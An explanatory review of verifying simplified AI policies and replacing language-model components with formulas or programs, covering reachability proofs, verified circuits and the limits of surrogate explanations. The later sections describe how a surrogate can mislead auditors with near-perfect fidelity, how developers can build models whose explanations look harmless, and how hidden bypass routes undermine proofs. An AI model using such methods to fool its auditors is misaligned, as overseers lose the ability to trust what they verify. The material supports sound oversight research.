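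This kind of pruning is risky for safety. A good policy rarely visits an emergency branch, so removing it may barely change the average reward. For example, pruning could remove the robot's rule for a shelf that suddenly appears at close range. An overseer should therefore verify a tree after pruning.

### Following a box of states

Reachability analysis can prove that a policy stays safe over many steps. It starts with a set of possible states and calculates every state that the system could reach next. If all of these are in the safe set, it repeats the calculation from the new states.

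The boxes of a decision tree suit this method well. Take the small braking tree described above, and suppose the robot is between 2.0 and 2.4 metres from the shelf and moving at 1.5 to 1.6 metres per second. At these speeds the tree brakes below 2.2 metres, so we cut the box there and apply the robot's equations to each piece:

| | Closer piece | Farther piece |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 2.0 to 2.2 m | 2.2 to 2.4 m |
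| Action | Brake fully | Hold speed |
| Next distance | 1.845 to 2.055 m | 2.04 to 2.25 m |
| Next speed | 1.4 to 1.5 m/s | 1.5 to 1.6 m/s |

The closest and fastest start gives the lowest distance, 2.0 − 0.16 + 0.005 = 1.845 metres. Both new boxes are clear of the shelf, so every start in the original box is safe for this step. At the next step, braking applies to the whole first box, but the second box straddles 2.2 metres and has to be split again. The number of boxes can grow quickly with each step.

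The new boxes are slightly too big because they include states the robot can't reach. For example, a robot ends up at 1.845 metres only if it started at 1.6 metres per second, and its new speed is then 1.5, but the box also contains the state with that distance and a speed of 1.4. The extra states don't change the verdict here, since none is more dangerous than the worst reachable one. In other systems an unreachable state may lie outside the safe set, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, although a "safe" verdict is still a proof, as with the interval checks on formulas.

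### VESPA: training on the verifier's counterexamples

When a policy fails verification, training new ones until one happens to pass is slow. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the failures to repair the tree. It starts with trees trained by SYMPOL, so there is no teacher network to copy.

VESPA first runs reachability analysis on the tree, dropping any box of states that lies inside another box with the same action. If a box leaves the safe set, VESPA traces it backwards through the actions that led there. In CartPole it goes back 10 steps, because there is nothing left to learn once the pole has fallen. It then trains the tree further, starting half of the training runs in the traced regions and half from normal positions, so that the tree can still do its ordinary task. It verifies the new tree and keeps it if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

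High scores on CartPole were weak evidence of safety. The researchers tried to prove that each of six trees would keep the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. Three of the trees were made by VIPER and three by SYMPOL, and all had scored at least 490 out of 500. The researchers could not complete the proof for any of them, and for one it stopped after 27 steps. They could prove all six safe for ten steps, the length of the 2018 proof.

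For two of the six trees, the researchers confirmed the alarm by finding actual starting positions that led to failure. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. Of 21 trees they made with VIPER, 20 had at least one failure of this kind.

To see how much the counterexamples helped, König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same loop starting every practice run from normal positions.

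| | Before | VESPA | Same loop without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average score, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs ending in a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, VESPA reached an average of 85 proved steps after two rounds of training, and the other loop needed ten rounds. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs, so the true figures may be higher. The score probably dropped because the practice runs ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

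In MountainCar, "safe" means that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The researchers divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 slices and checked each one. Before the extra training, they could prove success for 56% of the slices on average. Earlier proofs for this task covered 15% to 30% of the starting positions.

Much of the improvement evidently comes from repeatedly training, verifying and keeping the better tree, since the loop without counterexamples also did well. The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because the 60 MountainCar runs started from only six different policies and the 48 CartPole runs from twelve.

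False alarms were rare in MountainCar, where a separate check found that 98.6% of the slices without a proof contained a real start from which the car arrived too late. They seem to matter more in CartPole, where splitting the part of the starting box that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes got the proof past that violation in 16 of 21 cases. König and colleagues argue that the effect of false alarms must be small because training on the counterexamples worked. This argument is not very strong, because practice near a dangerous region could help even if the tree would never have failed there.

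### Verifying the network directly

If a verifier could check the original network, the overseer wouldn't need a tree. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods for checking the network directly into two groups.

Single-step methods check one decision at a time. The user describes a region of inputs and the actions that would be wrong there, such as driving forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. The verifier then searches the region for an input that produces a wrong action, or calculates bounds on the network's outputs that prove there is none. The problem is NP-hard, and the time exact methods take can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Kohler and colleagues saw this growth even among tiny networks with at most two layers of 16 units. The leading tools calculate approximate bounds and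 split the region only where the bounds are too loose. They scale much better than exact solvers in the survey's tests, so verifiers can now handle larger networks than the 2018 Reluplex times suggest.

Multi-step methods follow the network and its environment together, as VESPA does with a tree. They face the same growth in the number of states to track, and a network's curved or slanted boundaries make it harder to divide the states exactly. Marzari and colleagues report that these methods have no standard benchmarks. Current methods still largely can't verify policies with memory or policies built on transformers.

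A single-step check is sometimes enough to prove a policy safe. The proof of the braking rule needs only one fact about the policy, that it brakes fully whenever the rule says to. The rest of the proof concerns the robot's equations. If a verifier shows that a small network brakes fully in every such state, the network is as safe as the rule, and there is no need to distil it. This approach requires finding the right condition first, which was easy for a robot approaching a shelf but may be very hard for a walking robot.

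| Route | Size of the case | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of a tree | 769 nodes, 7 inputs | One decision, near five chosen states |
| Solver applied to a tree and its environment | 31 nodes, 5 state variables | Toy Pong, for unlimited time |
| Lyapunov function for a tree | 3 nodes, 4 state variables | CartPole, close to upright |
| Reachability on a tree | Depth 7, 4 state variables | CartPole, about 93 steps on average |
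| Reachability on a tree | Depth 7, 2 state variables | MountainCar, all 200 steps in most runs |
| Single-step check of a network | Fully connected networks, on tasks such as LunarLander with 8 inputs | One decision at a time, over a region of states |
| Multi-step check of a network | No standard benchmark | Many steps, if the environment's equations are known |

The trees that handle the hardest tasks have no safety proofs. For HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 9,757-node tree that kept 96% of its teacher's score, but they didn't try to verify it. The monotone certificates mentioned earlier cover systems with thousands of variables, but only if those systems are monotone.

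None of these projects used a grammar that guarantees a policy's shape. A useful property for the braking robot's policy would be that it never brakes less hard when the shelf is closer. The monotone grammar could guarantee this property for every candidate formula, and a search like Hein and colleagues' could then pick the candidate that earns the most reward. This property alone wouldn't prevent a collision, since a policy that never brakes also has it.

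## Can parts of a language model be replaced?

The policies researchers have copied into trees and programs had at most a few hundred inputs, whereas a single component of even a small language model may take more than a thousand numbers and return as many. Nobody has turned a whole language model into formulas or code, but researchers have replaced individual components and measured how much worse the model becomes. One project has also proved something about the result.

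### From small networks to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automatically extracts Python programs from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from each step to the next. MIPS finds the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, runs it on many inputs and records the hidden states.

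In a network that adds binary numbers, the recorded states fall into four tight clusters, which can encode two bits: the digit to write down and the digit to carry. In other networks, the states lie on a grid that represents whole numbers. Suppose the states along one direction are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each state equals 1.5*k* + 0.2, where *k* is 1, 2, 4 or 5. A program can store *k* instead of the state. Once every state is a set of bits or integers, a finite table describes what the network does at each step, and a search for formulas condenses the table into code.

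MIPS was tested on 62 tasks that small networks had already learned perfectly, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Today's language models would surely solve more, but their solutions would not reveal what a network had learned. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), gives two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise blurred the grid and put wrong entries in the table. Others computed with continuous quantities, so no finite table could describe them. The binary adder that Tegmark's team proved correct in Dafny came from this work.

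In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) similarly turn small transformers into readable programs. They first translate the whole network into a program. This translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its internal numbers, behave linearly. But the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they delete every part whose removal barely changes the output and replace what they can with simple named operations. They count the simplified program as faithful if it gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

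The method often recovered short programs from transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data, but it failed on transformers that couldn't. This suggests that a short program can be recovered only when the network has learned a general rule. Even then, the program may disagree with the network on one input in ten, which makes it a weak basis for a proof about the network.

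A program can get a perfect test score and still be wrong on other inputs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied transformers designed to be converted directly into Python after training. One program labelled each number in a list with how often it occurred, and got every sampled test right. The solver Z3 then found that the program answered six when given seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but couldn't output seven, because no training example had needed that answer.

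A second model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. A test of 1,000 inputs chosen at random would miss all 42 about 88% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered every input correctly.

Converting these networks into code can also make them less accurate. During training, a network blends several options at each step, but the final program can use only one. One partly trained network got 90.5% of addition answers completely right, while the program extracted from it got only 14.2%.

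### Formulas for feed-forward layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's numbers separately.

Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to replace feed-forward networks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. Each of these networks takes 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again. No formula search can handle that many inputs, so they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the numbers vary most. They kept 32 for the input and 8 for the output, then searched for eight formulas to compute the output values from the input values.

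They measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. The unmodified model's perplexity was 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced the layers with formulas, when they compressed the inputs and outputs but kept the original networks in between, and when they removed the networks altogether.

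| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Networks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

For one layer, compression alone raises perplexity as much as compression and formulas together. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction in dimensions, rather than the search for formulas, limits the method. In the model's second layer, however, compression raised perplexity by about 5 and the formulas raised it by nearly 2,000.

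Replacing the network with formulas did only about a fifth less damage than removing it when one layer was changed, and about a third less when four were. Tan and colleagues began with the layers whose replacement hurt least, so these were also the layers that the model could most easily do without. Some of the formulas' advantage may come from the layer's average output, which the compression step adds back and none of the controls tests on its own.

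It is also odd that the formulas do better than the original networks when several layers change, because a faithful copy working from the same compressed inputs should do the same damage. The formulas may produce milder outputs that disturb the later layers less, which would lower perplexity but make the formulas less faithful to the networks.

Tan and colleagues present the replacement mainly as a way to make the model faster. With four layers replaced, the model ran 9.8% faster and used 10.7% less memory. With five replaced, it had the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary smaller model that ran 14% faster still. The formulas give an auditor little help, because every variable in them is a weighted mixture of 1,536 internal numbers that a reader can't interpret.

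One alternative is to make the layers readable from the start. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) describes feed-forward layers built from fuzzy versions of set operations such as intersection and difference, so that each unit is a named logical operator. Oskin reports that this doesn't reduce the language model's quality. The approach may help with future models, but it doesn't explain existing ones.

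### What does a small model compute when it multiplies?

SymTorch can also treat a whole language model as one component. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B arithmetic questions, recorded its answers and searched for formulas that fit them. For the product of two three-digit numbers *x* and *y*, the selected formula was

*y*(*x* + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin *x*)).

The formula gives the correct product plus a small error term. For 484 × 726, it gives about 165 less than the correct 351,384.

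For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but a longer one got a better PySR score. Tan and colleagues infer that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes systematic errors. For counting the 1s in a string of six digits, the correct formula was not on the front.

A language model is unlikely to calculate the sine of 484 when computing a product, so the sine term probably just fits some irregular mistakes in the sample. The formula may still be a fair summary of how far off the answers are, but it is poor evidence about how the model produces them.

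### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention heads with Python programs. For each token, a head assigns weights, which add up to 1, to the tokens it can draw on, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The programs replace only the first step, computing the weights from the text, while the model's learned parameters still determine what information passes along.

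To write the programs, the researchers ran each model on simple children's stories and summarised each head's strongest weights in a prompt. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a Python function to reproduce the pattern, and revised it once using the function's best and worst results. The whole library cost about $150.

A program's score is its overlap with the real head, which is the sum of the smaller of their two weights at each position divided by the sum of the larger. If a head gives 70% of its weight to the previous token and 30% to the first token, and a program gives all its weight to the previous token, the smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.54.

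The median overlap reached 70% in the best case. The paper gives the number of programs as fewer than 1,000 in its abstract but 1,664 in its methods section, one for each head in four models, possibly because one program can serve many heads. The best program for a head was nearly always one written for a different head. In TinyLlama, which has 704 heads, choosing each head's program from the whole library raised the average overlap from 28% to 67%. So the language model that wrote the programs was often wrong about the head it was examining, and much of the success came from having many programs to try.

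Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. When they deliberately used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

Deleting a head is a fairer comparison than substituting a wrong program, which can do more harm than deletion because it adds irrelevant information to the model. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with matching programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Many of the best-matched heads give most of their weight to the first token, which is easy to imitate, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that these heads contribute little to the model.

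Scores on six multiple-choice tests changed little when programs replaced 30% to 40% of the heads. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the programs capture almost everything those heads do. However, deleting the same heads instead gave nearly the same scores in GPT-2 until about half were gone, and in TinyLlama until about a third were. For those two models, the scores therefore don't show whether the programs reproduce what the heads do or whether the heads have little effect on these tests.

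### Four properties to prove

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) went further and proved properties of a replaced component. In his main task, the prompt contains an opening quotation mark, and the model has to choose between a single and a double closing mark. Somani studies circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components. To test a circuit on its own, he sets the contribution of every other connection to zero.

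| Property | What it means for quotation marks |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | On every listed prompt, the circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same choice |
| Edge necessity | Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | Small changes to the circuit's final numbers never change the choice |

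He first verified all four for a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters. The quotation circuit had three connections, and a second circuit, which chose between square and curly closing brackets, had six. Each task had only 128 possible inputs.

A model the size of GPT-2 is much harder for a solver to handle, partly because each normalisation step divides by a standard deviation, which involves square roots and division. Somani gradually replaced all 25 of these steps with fixed scaling while training continued. The model's loss rose by 0.0087, which means its perplexity rose by less than 1%. He had also swapped two other functions for ones that solvers handle more easily. Together, the changes raised perplexity by about 7% compared with an ordinary GPT-2 he trained himself.

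### The circuit that needed every head

Somani next searched this larger model for small circuits. He selected them on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones.

The bracket circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right. A second search, with more prompts, produced a circuit that got 255 of 256 right. A third produced one that got all 512 new prompts right, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The quotation circuit from the same search had 17 connections and got 511 of 512 prompts right.

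Both tasks require the model to find the opening mark and copy its type, so the difference comes from how this particular model spreads the work across its components rather than from the difficulty of the task. An overseer who wants to isolate a behaviour therefore can't tell from its description whether three connections will be enough or whether it involves every head.

Searching had not produced a small circuit that was always right, so Somani decided to build one. He replaced the learned weighting in two heads from an earlier quotation circuit with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. The programs' selections are fixed for a given prompt, so the solver no longer has to multiply one unknown by another.

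### Right answers from the wrong part

Installing the programs caused some errors, so Somani retrained the whole model to correct them. The retrained model answered every prompt correctly and its perplexity stayed within the limit he had set, so the replacement had worked by the usual standard.

Then he switched both programs off, and the model still gave the same answers because another part of the network was producing them. He had included a penalty in training to make the model depend on the programs, but it only made the model less confident without them and didn't change its choices.

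To find out whether retraining had created this bypass, Somani deleted the two original heads from the model as it was before he installed any programs. The model still got 1,256 of 1,280 prompts right. When he deleted the whole circuit that contained the heads, it got 710 right, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The model already had a backup route that covered 98% of the prompts, and retraining only needed to extend it to the other 24.

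Even if the programs had done nothing, the model would have been right on 1,256 prompts before any retraining, so its correct behaviour after the replacement was almost no evidence that the programs worked.

Retraining the rest of a network around a replacement is less risky when no other component can do the replaced component's work. For example, the linear encoder that Tan and colleagues retrained around their Lorenz formulas couldn't take over the nonlinear part. Transformers don't have this restriction, because each component adds its output to a running total that all later components can use. Information can therefore flow around any one component.

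A bypass matters for safety even when every answer is correct. Suppose an engineer fits the warehouse robot with a verified brake controller but leaves the old neural one connected. The robot may brake perfectly in every test because of the old controller, in which case a proof about the new one doesn't establish what the robot will do.

### Freezing everything else

Somani solved part of this problem by restricting what training could change. He froze every parameter outside the two program heads and recorded a hash that would reveal any change to them. He trained only the weights that carry information through those heads.

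To see why this prevents a new bypass, let *p* be what the programs select, *w* the trainable weights and *x* the prompt. The model's output is *F*(*wp*, *x*), where *F* contains only frozen parameters. With the programs switched off, the output is *F*(0, *x*), which doesn't contain *w*. Training can't change this output, so any improvement has to come through the programs.

The measurements agreed. After this training, the model got all 1,280 prompts right, and with the programs switched off, it again got 1,256 right. Even the most restricted version, which trained only one volume control for each head, corrected all the errors.

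Freezing leaves the existing backup route in place. In the full model, the programs determine whether the answer is right on only 24 prompts. But an overseer now knows how large the backup route is and that training did not enlarge it, which ordinary retraining can't guarantee.

### What exactly did the proof cover?

A final search over the same prompts showed that one of the two program heads was unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three connections. The tokens' initial numbers go to the first feed-forward network, its output goes to the program head, and the head's output determines the scores for the two quotation marks. Somani verified all four properties for this circuit on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Removing any one connection makes the circuit choose wrongly on 640 prompts, half of the total, which is no better than guessing.

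Three of the properties concern a finite list of prompts, so an exact calculation for each prompt settles them. Robustness covers infinitely many possible changes and needs an argument. The circuit ends with a list of numbers *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and each quotation mark's score is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Let *u*ᵢ be the weights for the correct mark, *v*ᵢ the weights for the other, and *m* the correct mark's lead. If each *r*ᵢ changes by at most *ε*, the lead shrinks by at most

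*ε*(|*u*₁ − *v*₁| + |*u*₂ − *v*₂| + …).

The choice therefore stays the same as long as *ε* is smaller than *m* divided by the sum in brackets. For example, if the lead is 3 and the sum is 150, no change smaller than 0.02 can alter the choice. Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest limit was 0.015, so Somani could prove robustness to changes of 0.01. Removing normalisation made this simple formula possible. With another kind of normalisation, his verifier's results had sometimes been inconclusive.

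Somani acknowledges that this result covers little. He used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the programs, train the weights, select the circuit and verify it. The solver found at least one input outside those prompts that makes the circuit fail. The proof compares only the scores of the two marks, so the model could still score another token higher than both. He hasn't yet built a bracket circuit this way.

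The proof also covers the circuit only when the rest of the model is switched off. In normal use, the rest of the model contributes to the scores too, and the evidence that the full model chooses correctly comes from testing it on the 1,280 prompts. The program replaces only the rule for selecting tokens, and the circuit's first feed-forward network is still neural.

In a separate experiment, Somani left a circuit unchanged and tried to describe it with a program. He trained a small network to imitate the circuit, then compared the program with the imitation. For quotation marks, the program matched every example used to choose it, but a solver found a three-token input on which the program picked the wrong mark. A program for a bracket task passed the same check. An auditor who can't alter a model could use this method to test a proposed explanation, but the proof would apply only to the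 imitation unless someone also checked that the imitation matched the circuit on every input.

### Replaced, measured and proved

| | Tan and colleagues | Hayes and colleagues | Somani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | Feed-forward networks in up to 10 of 28 layers | The weighting of tokens in a growing share of heads | The weighting of tokens in two heads, one of which stayed in the final circuit |
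| Still neural | Everything else | What the heads pass along, and everything else | What the heads pass along, and everything else |
| Measured | Perplexity, speed and memory | Overlap, perplexity and multiple-choice scores | Perplexity, and choices on 1,280 prompts |
| Effect of deleting the part instead | Perplexity up 0.565 for one layer, against 0.444 with formulas | Worse than programs in two models, about the same in TinyLlama for the first quarter of heads | 1,256 of 1,280 prompts still right |
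| Proved | Nothing | Nothing | Four properties of a three-connection circuit on the listed prompts |

The row on deletion matters most for judging the replacements. A language model can lose many of its parts without much visible harm, so a replacement has to do clearly better than deleting the part before it can be said to do the original's work. Compared with deletion, the programs for attention heads in GPT-2 and Llama-3B did reasonably well on perplexity, and the formulas for feed-forward layers did only a little better.

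None of these projects used a grammar that guarantees convexity or monotonicity. Somani did restrict the language his programs are written in, but he did so to guarantee that a solver could handle every program. Monotonicity would also mean little for a rule that selects tokens, because tokens, like whole texts, have no natural order.

Somani suggests training the model to move behaviours as spread out as bracket matching into a symbolic module, while keeping a guarantee about what happens when the module is off. He hasn't tried this, and it would change the model much more than his quotation experiment did.

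## What does the symbolic form lose, and what does a proof about it show?

A shape guarantee can itself force the student to be wrong. Suppose a pillar stands in the warehouse robot's path, and *x* is how far the robot swerves in metres, with negative numbers for the left. The robot's learned cost is (*x*² − 1)² for *x* between −1.5 and 1.5. This cost is 0 at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, where the robot passes the pillar on the left or right, and 1 at *x* = 0, where it hits the pillar.

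Let *g* be a convex student whose error never exceeds *ε*. Then *g*(0) is at least 1 − *ε*, while *g*(−1) and *g*(1) are at most *ε*. Convexity requires *g*(0) to be no higher than the average of *g*(−1) and *g*(1), so 1 − *ε* ≤ *ε*, which means *ε* is at least 0.5. More data or a longer search can't lower this bound, because the argument covers every convex function.

For any teacher, there is a limit to how closely a convex student can match it, and we can find that limit from the teacher's convex envelope, the highest convex function that never rises above the teacher. Let *G* be the largest gap between the teacher and its envelope. If a convex student *g* stays within *ε* of the teacher, then *g* − *ε* is convex and never rises above the teacher, so it can't rise above the envelope either. The teacher is therefore at most *g* + *ε*, which is at most the envelope plus 2*ε*. So *ε* is at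 least *G*/2, and raising the envelope by *G*/2 gives a student with exactly that error. For the pillar, the envelope is 0 between −1 and 1 and equals the teacher elsewhere, so *G* is 1 and the smallest possible error is 1/2.

That best student is flat at 0.5 from −1 to 1, so driving into the pillar scores the same as going round it. A student that minimises the average squared error has the same fault, since it is flat at 0.44 from about −1.29 to 1.29. The slope at *x* = 0 is zero, so an optimiser that starts there stays there. The proof of convexity is correct and the optimiser has found a global minimum, but the robot hits the pillar. An engineer could fit a separate convex cost for each side and compare the two minima, but would first have to notice that the problem has two sides.

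### How much of a proof carries over to the network?

Suppose now that a student *g* is monotone and stays within *ε* of its teacher *T* on every input in some domain. For any two inputs *x* ≤ *y*,

*T*(*x*) ≤ *g*(*x*) + *ε* ≤ *g*(*y*) + *ε* ≤ *T*(*y*) + 2*ε*.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses monotonicity. So the teacher's output can fall by at most 2*ε* as the input grows. Similarly, if the student is convex, the teacher can rise above the straight line between two points on its graph by at most 2*ε*.

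We learn more by keeping the student's own rise in the calculation, which gives *T*(*y*) − *T*(*x*) ≥ *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*) − 2*ε*. The proof therefore shows more about the network where the formula is steep than where it is nearly flat. For the clearance reward 3 tanh(2*s*) with *ε* = 0.05, the formula rises by 2.28 between no clearance and half a metre, so the teacher's reward must rise by at least 2.18. Beyond 1.2 metres the formula rises by only another 0.05, so the teacher's reward could fall there.

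It is hard to prove that the student is within *ε* of the teacher on every input, because a verifier has to bound the network's output over the whole domain. Distillation was meant to avoid this kind of network verification, and a verifier that can do it could often check the network's monotonicity directly. But once the bound is proved, many properties can be proved on the formula with little computation and carried over to the network with some slack.

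Without such a proof, an overseer can only test samples. If the error stays within *ε* on 10,000 fresh, independent inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that it exceeds *ε* on at most about 0.03% of inputs from the same source. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, the error could still exceed *ε* every five or six minutes on average. The bound also no longer applies when the source changes, as it does when a policy trains against a distilled reward.

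Averaging fidelity over all inputs hides even more, because a student can fit much worse in some regions than in others. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on Californian house prices using the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate (a student that explains a model) to the network. The surrogate captured about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs over that range, but only 29% in the lowest-income tenth. Similarly, if the robot needs to brake in 1% of states, a student that never brakes agrees with the network in 99% of states, but in none of those where braking is needed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a partial remedy, which is to measure fidelity separately for each class of output.

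### Three uses, three readings of the same proof

If the student replaces the network or runs beside it as a safeguard, the proof covers the deployed software, so the 2*ε* argument is unnecessary. The proved property may still not be the one that matters, as the pillar example shows.

An auditor needs to know about a network's rare failures, but the search for a short formula can discard them. Suppose a network fails to brake in one state out of 10,000, and a formula that omits this failure has a squared error of 1 in that state. The omission adds 0.0001 to the loss. If the loss is otherwise 0.0099, an exception that takes six extra nodes has a PySR score of ln(0.0100/0.0099)/6, or about 0.002, and the selection rule discards it. Inspecting the inputs where the formula and network disagree most would help, but only if the sample contains the failure.

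### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong", because if a surrogate matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which explanations to trust. An overseer also has to troubleshoot two models.

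Rudin's more important point is that a surrogate may give the same answers as the original model but use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. The linear fit couldn't show whether it did, and Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

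Her alternative is to use a readable model from the start. A rule list based on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Her argument therefore supports deploying a student in place of its teacher rather than using it to audit the teacher. It is most convincing for tabular data with meaningful features, where she reports little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. But a readable model that performs well enough isn't always available, since the trees trained to control walking robots did far worse than their teachers.

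### What near-perfect agreement can hide

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead. Their proof uses two inputs that are always equal in the data. The black box bases its decisions on one, and the surrogate uses the other. Suppose our robot has a camera and a laser that both measure distance and agree in every log. The network brakes based on the camera reading and the formula based on the laser reading, so the network and the formula never disagree on logged data. When dirt covers the camera, the formula still brakes and the network doesn't. This doesn't contradict the 2*ε* result, which requires the network and the formula to agree on every input in the domain, including those where the sensors differ.

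They also tested the effect on people. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and wrote three surrogates for it, some designed to mislead. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses past jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
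|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. Students could not have detected the problem from fidelity, because the most misleading surrogate scored less than one point below the one that was not misleading. When six other participants could question the model through several surrogates, only one of the six trusted the model.

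A developer who wants to pass an audit could exploit this. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites work on building models whose explanations always look harmless.

Models can also agree on answers for different reasons when nobody intends it. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. They measured how well one model's confidence predicted another's, then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each model's answer shifted. The median *r*² (the share of variation explained) was 0.72 for confidence but 0.45 for the shifts. Some of the agreement on confidence came from the models giving the same answers, and when both models were right, the shifts matched more closely than confidence did. These models were trained separately, not as teachers and students,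 but an auditor who studies an open model to learn about a closed one faces the same risk.

### Why copies fall short even when an exact copy exists

A larger student and more data may not close the gap. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* with neural students, some of which had the same design as their teachers. On handwritten digits, with a small network and plenty of examples, students agreed with their teachers more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of images in 100 categories, the best student of a five-network teacher agreed with it on only 86% of test images.

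When the student and teacher had the same design, an exact copy existed but training failed to find it, so capacity wasn't the main obstacle. Increasing the training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. When Stanton and colleagues started the student's weights more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A formula can't be started this way because it has no weights in common with its teacher.

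Stanton and colleagues also measured how often a student agreed with a teacher it had never copied, a control that few distillation studies include. Agreement was often nearly as high as for the teacher's own student. Two good models agree because both are usually right, so a fidelity of 85% may reflect very little copying.

Later work found the same gap. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fidelity always stayed below 100%, although it rose with the benefit of distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance. So a student can perform well without being a good copy. This is convenient for deployment, but it means an auditor can't take good performance as a sign that the student resembles the teacher network.

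A student may also copy its teacher's errors. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate matched the network with an *R*² of 0.92 but predicted actual costs with an *R*² of 0.67, while a linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78. If the network's errors had been unrelated to its inputs, the two linear models would have been nearly identical. The surrogate had probably copied a systematic error from the network while losing the nonlinear part that made the network more accurate.

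### Can a false explanation still be useful?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that a false simplification is acceptable if it distorts only what makes no difference to the question. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect the result. A Dutch pollution model fails this test because it assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, which shifted blame from motorways to farms.

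Sullivan suggests two ways to check a surrogate: test whether it gives the same output as the model on every input, or test whether the model's decision stays the same when we remove the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The formula that uses the laser would fail the second check, because covering the camera changes what the network does. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this check, and she concludes that popular methods such as LIME often fail as idealisations.

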